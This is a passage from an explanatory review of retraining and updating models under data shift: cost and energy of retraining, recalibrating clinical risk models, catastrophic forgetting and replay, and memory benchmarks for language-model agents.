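The error bound added about 6 units to the cost and removed all seven violations. But the ranking of the policies by cost depends on assumed prices. Lamaakal and colleagues priced a retraining at 12 units and a label at 0.05, so one retraining costs as much as 240 labels. A hospital that pays pathologists to label images may have a very different ratio.

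This controller acts unless the data show that the model is safe, whereas the monitor by Podkopaev and Ramdas acts only when the data show harm. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 20%, and 150 randomly chosen cases have an error rate of 12%. With a margin of ten points, the true rate could be as high as 22%, so the controller hands cases over. The monitor does nothing, because the data don't show that the rate exceeds 20%. Missing evidence of safety is a good reason for a cheap and reversible step such as handing over cases, but a weak reason for a $10,000 retraining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* uses the same bound to trigger both, although the waiting time limits how often the controller retrains.

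*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) similarly assigns separate costs to retraining, alerting staff and restoring an earlier version. According to the paper, earlier work on retraining budgets considered only when to retrain. When a shock makes the earlier version outdated too, the practical choice is usually between alerting staff and retraining.

### Energy

Energy is one part of c that researchers have measured directly. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared scheduled and drift-triggered retraining for models that predict disk failures at the storage company Backblaze and failed computing jobs at Alibaba and Google. The scheduled retraining was monthly for Backblaze, weekly for Alibaba and daily for Google. For drift-triggered retraining, they used three detectors that applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to all input features, to a compressed version of them, or only to the most important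 ones.

The table compares each schedule with the most economical suitable detector, using only recent data for retraining.

| Data | Period | Fixed schedule | Drift-triggered | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | 6 months | 6.3 kJ | 5.9 kJ | 6% |
| Alibaba | 1 month | 191.3 kJ | 106.9 kJ | 44% |
| Google | 2 weeks | 427.0 kJ | 393.7 kJ | 8% |

These figures include the detector's own energy use, which was less than 4% of the total. The choice of detector mattered much more. On the Google data, the detectors that used compressed or selected features raised so many alarms that they consumed more energy than daily retraining. On the Alibaba data, the detector that used all features consumed little energy because it never raised an alarm, and the model's AUROC was at least four points lower than with the other methods.

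No detector was best in every case. The detector that used all features was the best choice for Google but useless for Alibaba, where the one that used the most important features did best. That second detector was wasteful for Google. A team therefore has to test several detectors on its own past data and check accuracy as well as energy use, since a detector that misses every change seems very energy-efficient.

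The amounts of energy are small. Extrapolated to a year, daily retraining on the Google data would use 11.1 megajoules, or about 3 kilowatt-hours, and the detector would save about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues left language models and other deep networks to later work.

Larger models can need far more energy to retrain. For their wildlife photographs, Regol and colleagues searched 188 pretrained image models for the best one to fine-tune in each period, and training took two days on four H100 graphics processors. If each processor drew 700 watts throughout, training would have used about 134 kilowatt-hours, more than 40 times the yearly figure for Google's random forests. At that scale, an unnecessary retraining wastes a noticeable amount of energy.

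### Labels and staff time

For small models, labour costs far more than computing. The $10,000 retraining in the example might consist of $5,000 for labelling (3,000 labels at two minutes each, or 100 hours at $50 an hour), $4,800 for engineering and checking (60 hours at $80 an hour), and $200 for computing. Halving the labelling time would shorten the best interval between retrainings from 20 weeks to about 17, while free computing would shorten it only to 19.8.

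Monitoring takes labour too. Labelling 80 random cases a week at the same rate costs about $133, or nearly $7,000 a year. A comparison between a drift trigger and a fixed schedule should include this cost, but energy measurements leave it out.

Hospitals have particular trouble finding the staff, since a single hospital may run many models and changes in care can affect several of them at once. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, divide the upkeep into four kinds of work:

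- Preventive work happens during development. Data scientists choose inputs and training methods that should stay stable, or build models that learn continuously.
- Preemptive work follows announced changes, such as new treatment guidelines or software updates. Clinicians and technical staff have to work out which models each change will affect.
- Responsive work relies on automatic monitoring of inputs and performance, which triggers updates or a review. It can also trigger updates that make no clinical difference.
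- Reactive work begins when doctors or nurses report a problem. It adds to the workload of busy staff, and patients may come to harm before anyone notices.

Hospitals have long relied mainly on complaints, which Davis and colleagues want to keep as a last resort. They describe preemptive and reactive work as the most demanding for staff, but give no figures for the hours or money any kind of work requires. Preemptive work can make retraining unnecessary. If a software update moves a laboratory value to a different field, the model may appear to have deteriorated although its rule is still correct. Someone who knows about the update can reconnect the field far faster than a model can be retrained and checked.

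A team that retrains preemptively can't prepare for an unannounced shock, and one that retrains in response has to wait for enough new data. Complaints may then be the first useful signal, as they were with the sepsis alerts in Michigan.

A shock can also damage many models at once, so staff hours may run out before money does. The team should then start with the repairs that save the most money per hour of work. A model that loses $1,000 a week and takes 10 hours to repair should come before one that loses $2,000 a week and takes 60 hours.

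## Retraining quickly without losing earlier skills

When a shock has degraded a model's performance and the first new labels have arrived, a team has to choose how much of the model to change. The smallest update is recalibration, which corrects only the predicted probabilities. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, and the most drastic option is to train a new model from scratch. A larger update can fix more kinds of problems, but it needs more labelled cases, which are scarce just after a shock.

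### Recalibrating the probabilities

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied COVID-19 models at 12 hospitals in the New York area. The models estimate, at admission, a patient's probability of surviving for 28 days. The researchers built them on 7,346 patients from the first wave, up to 23 April 2020, and tested them on 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years. Survival rose from 77.0% in the first wave to 89.1% in the later period, as treatments, virus variants and vaccination changed.

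The models still ranked patients almost as well as before. The main one, a linear model, had an AUROC of 0.772 on first-wave patients at a hospital left out of training and 0.758 in the later period. But its probabilities became much less accurate, with the average gap between predicted and observed survival growing from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Survival had risen by 12.1 points, so most of this error probably came from the outdated survival rate.

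Recalibration replaces each predicted probability p with a corrected one, p′:

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b ln[p / (1 − p)]

The team fits only a and b to recent outcomes. A simpler version fixes b at 1 and fits only a. This is the right correction for label shift, because a change in how often an outcome occurs multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. In New York, the odds of survival rose from 3.35 to 8.17, a factor of 2.44, so a = ln 2.44 = 0.89. This correction would raise a patient's predicted survival from 70% to 85%.

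Levy and colleagues' system checked the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones and updated the model whenever the average gap exceeded three points. The table compares several kinds of update for the linear model and a model made of many decision trees.

| Update | Linear model: AUROC | Linear model: gap (points) | Trees: AUROC | Trees: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 11.9 | 0.762 | 10.9 |
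| Fit a only | 0.753 | 2.1 | 0.759 | 1.5 |
| Fit a and b | 0.755 | 1.6 | 0.759 | 1.6 |
| Refit the model with the same inputs | 0.749 | 1.4 | 0.749 | 1.5 |
| Choose the inputs again and refit | 0.758 | 1.9 | 0.736 | 1.7 |

Fitting one or two numbers worked about as well as refitting the whole model. For the trees, the most thorough update lowered AUROC by 0.026, perhaps because 2,000 patients were too few. Without updates, doctors who acted on the predictions would often have done worse than if they had treated all patients alike, but updating generally made the predictions useful again.

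Levy and colleagues chose the window size and the three-point threshold using data up to 15 November 2021. These data cover most of the test period, so the results look somewhat better than they should. The omicron wave began in mid-December, after this tuning, and the updated models performed about as well on omicron patients as on earlier ones.

Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive. So if a new virus made a cough more dangerous than chest pain, recalibration could not move patients with a cough to the top of the list.

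### How far back the training data should reach

Right after a shock, a team has a few relevant cases and many outdated ones. The old cases are biased, and estimates from the new ones are noisy. A simple calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how many patients with a cough now need admission. It knows the old rate well and has n new cases. If it gives weight w to the old rate and 1 − w to the rate among the new cases, the expected squared error is

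w²Δ² + (1 − w)²V, with V = s²/n

Here Δ is the true change in the rate and s² is the variance of a single outcome. The error is smallest when

w = V / (V + Δ²)

| True change in the rate | New cases | Best weight for the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 2% to 20% | 100 | 5% |
| 2% to 3% | 100 | 74% |
| 2% to 3% | 1,000 | 23% |

After a large shock, the hospital should rely mostly on new data even if it has only 20 new cases, but after a small change, 100 new cases are too noisy to replace the archive. Pooling all the cases works poorly after a large shock. With 10,000 old cases and 100 new ones, the old cases get 99% of the weight, so the pooled estimate is 2.2% when the true rate is 20%.

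If the rate drifts steadily, the team can instead use a window of the latest n cases. The window's average describes the situation about n/2 cases ago. If the rate changes by δ per case, the squared error is therefore about (δn/2)² + s²/n, which is smallest at

n = (2s²/δ²)^(1/3)

For an outcome that occurs in about 11% of cases (s² ≈ 0.1) and drifts by one percentage point per 1,000 cases, the best window is about 1,260 cases. If the drift is ten times as fast, the best window is about 270 cases. These figures are for estimating a single rate, and a model with many parameters needs more data, which favors longer windows.

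The window of 2,000 patients in New York covered about 11 days of the study's admissions in the first wave, but 55 days on average over the next two years. The wait for outcomes was always 28 days. Levy and colleagues also ran a simulation in which every outcome was known immediately, which made updating look better than it could be in practice.

Changes in record-keeping can make old data unusable even if the patients have not changed. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) cite an earlier finding that the AUROC of models predicting death in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. A team should look for such breaks before extending a training window across them.

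In practice, nobody knows Δ or δ in advance, so a team can hold back its latest labelled cases, train a model on each of several windows or weightings, and keep the model that best predicts the held-back cases. With only a few dozen held-back cases, the team can detect large differences between models but not small ones.

### Starting from the old weights or from scratch

In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared ways to adapt a neural network that predicts sepsis six hours ahead. They used 216,536 intensive-care stays from three databases: HiRID from Switzerland, and MIMIC-IV and eICU from the United States. They trained a model on one database and moved it to another, so the shift is between hospitals, not over time. The shift was large, with 18 to 29 of 48 measurements, such as blood pressure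 and calcium, differing clearly between each pair of databases.

The table shows, for one type of network, how many new cases a model trained from scratch needs before it beats an old model used unchanged. The values are AUROCs. The old model was trained on eICU data in the first column and on HiRID data in the other two.

| Training data from the new database | HiRID (24,055 stays) | MIMIC-IV (51,373 stays) | eICU (99,963 stays) |
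|---|---|---|---|
| None (old model, unchanged) | 0.689 | 0.665 | 0.610 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.523 | 0.624 |
| 10% | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.630 |
| 20% | 0.675 | 0.718 | 0.617 |
| 50% | 0.699 | 0.751 | 0.679 |
| 100% | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.702 |

With 5% of HiRID (about 1,200 stays, only about 76 of which involved sepsis), the new model was far worse than the old one. It overtook the old model at between 4,800 and 12,000 stays. In MIMIC-IV, about 5,000 stays were enough, and in eICU the new model was slightly ahead from the start.

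A team can usually do better than either of these options by combining old and new. Tranchellini and colleagues tested four ways to do so:

- A last-layer update freezes most of the old network and trains only its final layers on new data. The researchers call this "fine-tuning".
- A full update starts from the old weights and trains all of them on new data, with a lower learning rate (smaller steps) and other precautions against overfitting. They call this "retraining", although it is also fine-tuning in the usual sense.
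- Pooling trains a new model on all old and new cases together.
- Alignment also trains on both, but adds a penalty if the network's internal features have different distributions in old and new data. The total loss is the loss on old cases, plus the loss on new cases, plus λ times the difference between the distributions.

The last-layer update, the most common method in earlier research, consistently did poorly. With up to 8,000 new stays, the full update was best and pooling was second. Both beat the last-layer update and the unchanged model by up to 14% in AUROC. With 8,000 to 32,000 new stays, alignment was best, and its results also varied least. With more than 32,000, pooling had the highest average AUROC across three types of network, though the full update was still ahead for the type in the table.

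A likely reason the last-layer update did poorly is that the frozen layers still process measurements as if they came from the old hospital. In one database, for example, values for immature white blood cells ranged from 0 to 100%, while in the others they ranged from 0 to 10%. The final layer can only recombine what the earlier layers pass on. A last-layer update may be enough if the earlier layers still work well. At six of seven Toronto hospitals, such an update improved a model that predicts deaths. The Toronto hospitals probably differ less from each other than Swiss and American intensive-care units do.

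The ranking may not hold after a shock that changes the correct answers. Tranchellini and colleagues applied the same definition of sepsis everywhere and did not study concept drift. Pooling and alignment both keep training on old labels, some of which are wrong after concept drift. A full update uses the old data only through its starting weights, which training on new cases can overwrite. A full update is therefore the more natural first choice for a team with few labels and signs of concept drift, though the study did not test this.

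### Updating through the pandemic in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested a neural network over time, using the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at the seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The network used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

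The drift detector applies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to a classifier's outputs, so it doesn't need data on patients' outcomes. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the classifier's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A change in how often doctors order a test can therefore affect a model more than a change in how the laboratory performs it.

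The detector found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic with the time before it. But when they moved a 14-day window through the data, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Over the whole pandemic, more ordinary weeks probably diluted the few unusual ones. A team that tests only long periods can therefore miss a short shock.

Subasri and colleagues found that updates triggered by the detector did better than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best results came from updating every 120 days with data from the previous 60 days, and from testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time with a p-value threshold of 0.01. Training on all patients worked better than training only on those whose outcome the model had predicted correctly. Every fixed schedule updated the model more often than the best triggered version, so the advantage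 may come partly from fewer updates rather than better timing.

In the most striking but also most doubtful result, Subasri and colleagues report that triggered updates raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a locked model that was never updated. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model's AUROC could have been at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. If the updated model reached 0.80, the locked one had 0.36 and usually gave patients who died a lower risk than patients who survived. Yet the model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five diagnostic groups for which the article gives figures. The article's main text gives only the difference, not the two AUROCs. The decimal point may be misplaced, since a gain of 0.044 would be plausible, but that is a guess.

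The researchers also don't describe a separate period for choosing the settings, so they apparently tuned the updates on the same 18 months they used to evaluate them. The study supports the conclusion that updating helped during the first wave (p = 0.007), but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much it helped.

### Why networks forget

In Toronto, longer training during an update led to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. The same problem appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on data from community hospitals. The more of this data they used, the worse the model became at academic hospitals.

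Forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for every task, and training on new data changes those weights to reduce the new error, regardless of what they did before. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to add three-digit numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and finally add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, learning each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones.

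Forgetting matters after a shock because old conditions may return. A hospital that adapts its model to a wave of infections will need the ordinary model again when the wave ends. The simplest protection is to store the old version, which is enough if the whole system switches back at once. If ordinary and unusual cases arrive together, a single model has to handle both.

The best-known remedy is replay, which mixes old cases into the new training data. The team has to choose these cases carefully, because a random sample of the archive includes some that are out of date. Suppose a virus changes which patients with a cough need admission but changes nothing for patients with chest pain. Replaying old chest-pain cases preserves a rule that is still correct, but old cough cases would teach the model the outdated rule again.

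Hospitals may be unable to keep old records for legal reasons, and a company that buys a model may never receive its training data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, describes methods that do not store old cases. Some reserve separate parts of a network for separate tasks. Others block changes in directions that would interfere with earlier tasks, or penalise changes to weights on which old skills depend. A well-known example of the last kind is elastic weight consolidation, which minimises

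new loss + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

θ*_i is the value of weight i before the update and θ_i its new value. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's old predictions react to that weight. To estimate it, the team takes the gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs on old cases, squares it and averages. This requires old cases once, before the team deletes them.

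The formula uses an approximation of the old loss. Training has brought that loss close to a minimum, where its slope is zero, so a small change in a weight raises it by about half the curvature times the square of the change. F_i estimates the curvature. Suppose two weights are at 0 after the old training, each contributes ½(θ − 1)² to the new loss, and λ is 1. Each weight then settles at 1/(1 + F_i). A weight with F_i = 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with F_i = 0.1 moves to 0.91, so the network learns mainly through weights that have little effect on its old skills.

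The approximation becomes inaccurate when weights move far, as they may have to after a large shock. It also treats each weight separately, although a network's weights work in combination. Like careless replay, it protects outdated rules as strongly as valid ones, because F_i measures how much a weight influences the old predictions, even if those predictions are no longer correct.

A network that receives many updates can also lose plasticity, meaning it gradually stops learning from new data. One cause occurs in networks whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. If an update makes a unit's input negative for every case, its gradient is also zero, and further training on similar cases cannot revive it. After many updates, a large share of the network may be inactive. A team can check for loss of plasticity by periodically training a fresh network on the same new data. If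 the fresh network learns noticeably better, the team has reason to retrain from scratch or reset the inactive units. Recalibration avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity because it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

### Updating a language model's weights

Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive, so developers fine-tune the existing weights repeatedly. Each round can damage what the model learned in earlier rounds. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark in which training on a sequence of new tasks weakened general ability, instruction-following and safety training.

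Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data and penalise this change directly:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × D(old model ‖ updated model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, measured on replayed text. Most developers who fine-tune someone else's model do not have its training data. But a language model can produce text that resembles that data, so the researchers replay the model's own output. This eliminated forgetting in the small model that learned arithmetic and sorting.

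They then tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced ordinary web and research text, such as the start of a clinical trial report, an article on Cinderella and some Python code. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the penalty, it learned Verilog and lost almost none of this accuracy.

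Text from another model's public training data worked equally well with the penalty. But when the researchers trained Llama to predict this text alongside the Verilog without the penalty, it forgot more than with no replay at all, probably because it had to learn a second unfamiliar source. The penalty avoids this because it only requires the updated model to make the same predictions as the old one, whatever the text.

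Replay also makes updates faster. A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of training steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate and still keep forgetting low, which helps a team that needs an update within hours.

None of this helps if the model has no room for new knowledge. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. The researchers trained two models with 6 million parameters each on English and a little Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. With the penalty, the first improved its Spanish without losing English. The second was almost full, so every gain in Spanish made its English worse. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, and such models may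 be the hardest to update.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less than smaller ones with the same initial loss. Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forgetting grew worse between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, though the larger models in that study may have had more ability to lose. Hou and colleagues' survey also describes a method that worked at a larger scale than Marek and colleagues' experiments. Developers raised the learning rate again and replayed a small amount of the original data, which let them train models of up to 10 billion parameters on new text with almost no loss on the old.

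Self-generated replay does little to protect rare facts, because a fact that the model mentions once in a million documents will hardly ever appear in the replayed text. That text resembles web pages more than conversations, and Marek and colleagues tested Llama for general knowledge but not for safety, so their results don't show that the method preserves a chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests. The penalty also favours the old model's answers even where a shock has made them wrong, so the developer should leave out replayed text on the affected topics.

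### Why online reinforcement learning forgets less

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers someone else has written. In online reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Hou and colleagues report that the second approach causes noticeably less forgetting, and they attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour.

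Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, A, B or C. It most often answers A, but a change in the world has made A wrong. B and C are both correct, but the developer's training examples all use C. The last two columns show how strongly each method initially pushes each answer's score, the number from which the model computes that answer's probability.

| Answer | Current probability | Correct now | Push from imitating C | Push from rewards |
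|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | No | −0.60 | −0.24 |
| B | 39% | Yes | −0.39 | +0.23 |
| C | 1% | Yes | +0.99 | +0.01 |

Imitation pushes C up and pushes every other answer down in proportion to that answer's probability. This lowers B even though B is correct. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward here is 0.40, so the push on B is 0.39 × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.23. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly shifts the model from A to B, an answer it already gave often.

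If both methods run until every answer is correct, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old is about 0.9 for reinforcement learning and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for imitation. A smaller change in behaviour on one question makes damage elsewhere less likely, because all questions share the same weights, but it does not guarantee less damage.

Self-distillation is meant to give the same benefit without a grader. One model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a correct worked example. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities on that text towards the teacher's. Because the student again learns from its own answers, it should stay closer to its old behaviour than if it copied the example. Hou and colleagues list self-distillation among the newest methods for continual learning. It depends on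 the teacher making good use of the extra information, so a weak model may gain little from it.

Reinforcement learning has a matching weakness after a shock, because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. If C were the only correct answer, the model would earn a reward once in 100 attempts and learn slowly. If the correct answer is the name of a virus discovered last week, the model will practically never produce it, so there is nothing to reward. Such facts have to come from new training text or from a memory outside the weights.

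## How language models and agents keep up after release

Once a developer releases a language model, its weights usually stay fixed, so news of a virus discovered last week can reach the model only as text. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, gives two reasons for keeping the weights fixed. Training on new material can overwrite old skills, and if every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could easily make the model racist. Fixed weights also simplify testing. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, points out that evaluators and users deal with the same model until the next release.

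A model with fixed weights can still cope with some sudden changes. Suppose an airline's customer-service agent is a language model that can search documents and query the booking database. One morning, a volcanic eruption closes an airport, the airline stops requiring a doctor's note for illness refunds, and engineers move the bookings to a new database with different table names. The agent has to adapt to a new fact, a changed rule and a changed environment.

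### Search, context, notes and new versions

The most common solution is retrieval, in which software searches the web or the company's documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. Meta researchers introduced the technique in 2020, according to Transformer, and ChatGPT and Gemini use it whenever they search the web. It can supply news of the airport closure as soon as one reliable page reports it. The new refund rule is harder to retrieve, because the old rule may appear in hundreds of documents and the new one in a single memo. A search that ranks passages by similarity to the question won't rank the memo higher for being newer. Retrieval can't help with the new database if nobody has documented it.

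Finding the right passage may also not be enough. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* lists other things a system has to do with new information, such as revising outdated beliefs and bringing up facts that are only implicitly relevant. For example, if an airport has closed, the system may need to bring up the closure when a customer asks only about a connecting flight.

A long context window lets an agent learn by trial and error. The window is the amount of text a model can process at once, and Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. If the window contains the agent's failed queries to a new database and the one that finally worked, the agent can reuse the working query. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it suits a changed environment because it requires no documentation. However, the record disappears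 when the conversation ends, and until then the operator pays to process it again with every request.

Notes and memory stores carry selected information from one conversation to the next. They can preserve the working query or the new refund rule in much less text than a full transcript. But notes can become outdated. If the agent saved "refunds for illness require a doctor's note" last month and the rule has since changed, nothing in the saved note shows the change.

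A new version of the model is trained on newer text, so it can absorb broad, lasting changes, including ones that no single document describes. But it arrives too late for the first days of a shock and contains nothing about the airline's private database. Customers can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model and which Google offers for Gemini. According to Transformer, LoRA is suitable for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

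### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests how well agents improve with experience when their weights stay fixed. It has 301 cases in six domains, and the cases in each domain share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working through them.

| Task | Cases | What earlier cases can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Fix bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are |
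| Map radio transmitters from noisy scans | 90 | Which transmitters exist but are silent |
| Estimate survival with an invented disease | 20 | Which patient traits matter across studies |
| Answer questions about a product database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Play poker against rule-based opponents | 120 | How each opponent bets |
| Forecast furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows by product and store |

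A strong model can score well without learning anything, so the benchmark runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every case. With r₁ for the average reward with experience, r₀ for the average reward without it and r_max for the highest possible reward, the normalised gain is

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

On the database task, a correct answer after q exploratory queries earns 1 − q/15 points and a wrong answer earns none. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, earned 8.2 of 40 points without experience and 22.1 with it. The 13.9-point gain is about 44% of the 31.8 points it missed without experience.

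After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. They rename one table and remove some of its rows, split a date column in two, and add a column with updated prices without removing the old one. Some of these changes are harder for an agent to notice than others. A query that uses the table's old name fails with an error, but a query for the old prices still runs and returns outdated numbers.

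The table shows results across all six domains. "Plain context" keeps the whole history in the prompt. The notepad stores notes that the model writes for itself, Mem0 extracts individual facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. A reward of 0% equals GPT-5.4's performance without experience, and 100% is the maximum.

| Model | System | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
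|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.3 |
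| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain context | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as plain context with the same model and gained less than half as much. The conclusion is much less clear for Mem0, which gained the same amount as plain context. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than plain context. The margins of error are also wide, at ±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with plain context.

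On the migrated database, Claude Code outperformed plain context with the same model, scoring 22.1 points to 15.0. Mem0 scored 17.2 and plain context with GPT-5.4 scored 13.9, but chance could explain that difference. Claude Code condenses its history as it grows, which may remove outdated details, but OpenAI's Codex also condenses its history and scored only 9.6. These totals cover all 40 questions, so they don't show how quickly each system recovered after the migration.

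### Outdated beliefs and overreactions

Asawa and colleagues report that models often kept relying on wrong conclusions they had drawn from early cases, even after feedback that their answers were incorrect. They give no count of these failures, and the two failures they describe in detail are of other kinds.

In the sales task, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for king bed frames in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next round, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 to 580. The overall feedback score had barely changed between the rounds, from 0.945 to 0.936. In the survival task, an agent that had been given 14 earlier studies made the same estimate for 28 of 36 patient groups because the current study lacked the variables that defined them, even though earlier studies had contained useful evidence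 on those groups.

Memory can also make an agent perform worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when it kept no memory between hands, but only 115 with its notepad. The opponent's strategy changed four times, so the model's notes on an earlier strategy may have misled it.

The first case after a change is the most relevant to a shock, since the agent has no feedback yet from the new conditions. Asawa and colleagues split the gain into a part from these first cases and a part from the rest. For GPT-5.4 with plain context, almost none of the gain came from the first cases. However, the calculation weights each part by its share of all cases, which weakens this evidence. In the database task, only 2 of 40 cases are first cases, so their contribution would be small regardless.

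Other tests suggest that outdated memories are a general problem. The blog bayesiansapien (2026) describes STALE, a benchmark with 400 scenarios that tests whether agents notice when a stored memory is no longer valid. The best of the leading models scored 55.2% in May 2026. Deleting the outdated record may not solve the problem. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), a privacy study, warns that an agent may have copied the same information into summaries, caches and search indexes. The airline could delete its note about doctors' certificates and still have the old rule in a summary.

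### Task sequences and what an agent can reuse

*AGENTCL*, a framework by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (June 2026), examines how the choice of tasks affects such results. Continual Learning Bench compares an agent with and without experience on the same sequence of tasks. *AGENTCL* also compares controlled sequences, designed so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with naive sequences, which are put together without ensuring that anything can be reused.

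On controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new lessons. On naive sequences, these differences were hard to see, and memory often helped only slightly and sometimes lowered performance. Just after a shock, an agent's work may resemble a naive sequence, because less of its earlier experience still applies. A memory system that does well when experience can be reused could then make the agent perform worse. Both benchmarks have so far tested only methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

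### Results with newer models

By late 2026, the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed only the original twelve systems. Some of its figures differ considerably from the paper's. For example, the notepad's reward with Sonnet 4.6 is 13.2% on the leaderboard and 3.5% in the paper, and its gain with GPT-5.4 is 15.6% on the leaderboard and 7.8% in the paper. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 now has a larger gain than plain context (22.4% against 18.9%), and with Sonnet 4.6, plain context and Claude Code are tied at 24.1%.

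The newest results come from *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta. They mixed the six tasks with 97 customer-service conversations at a bank, so a poker hand might follow a database question. They compared starting fresh on every case, keeping one shared history, and keeping a separate history for each group of related cases. In the third setup, a language model decides which history each case belongs to. A fourth version also chooses among five kinds of memory, including three statistical models for numerical data. The table gives normalised rewards.

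| Model | Fresh start | One history | Separate histories | Separate histories and choice of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0% | 16.8% | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.8% | 16.9% | 34.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −5.5% | −3.0% | 21.1% | 21.3% |

A single shared history barely helped, and for Opus 5 it was slightly worse than no history. The full system also cost 65–72% less than the shared history. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar effect with individual lessons. A rule for repairing mistakes on one kind of task improved performance when the system retrieved it only for that task, but lowered it when the system retrieved it for every task.

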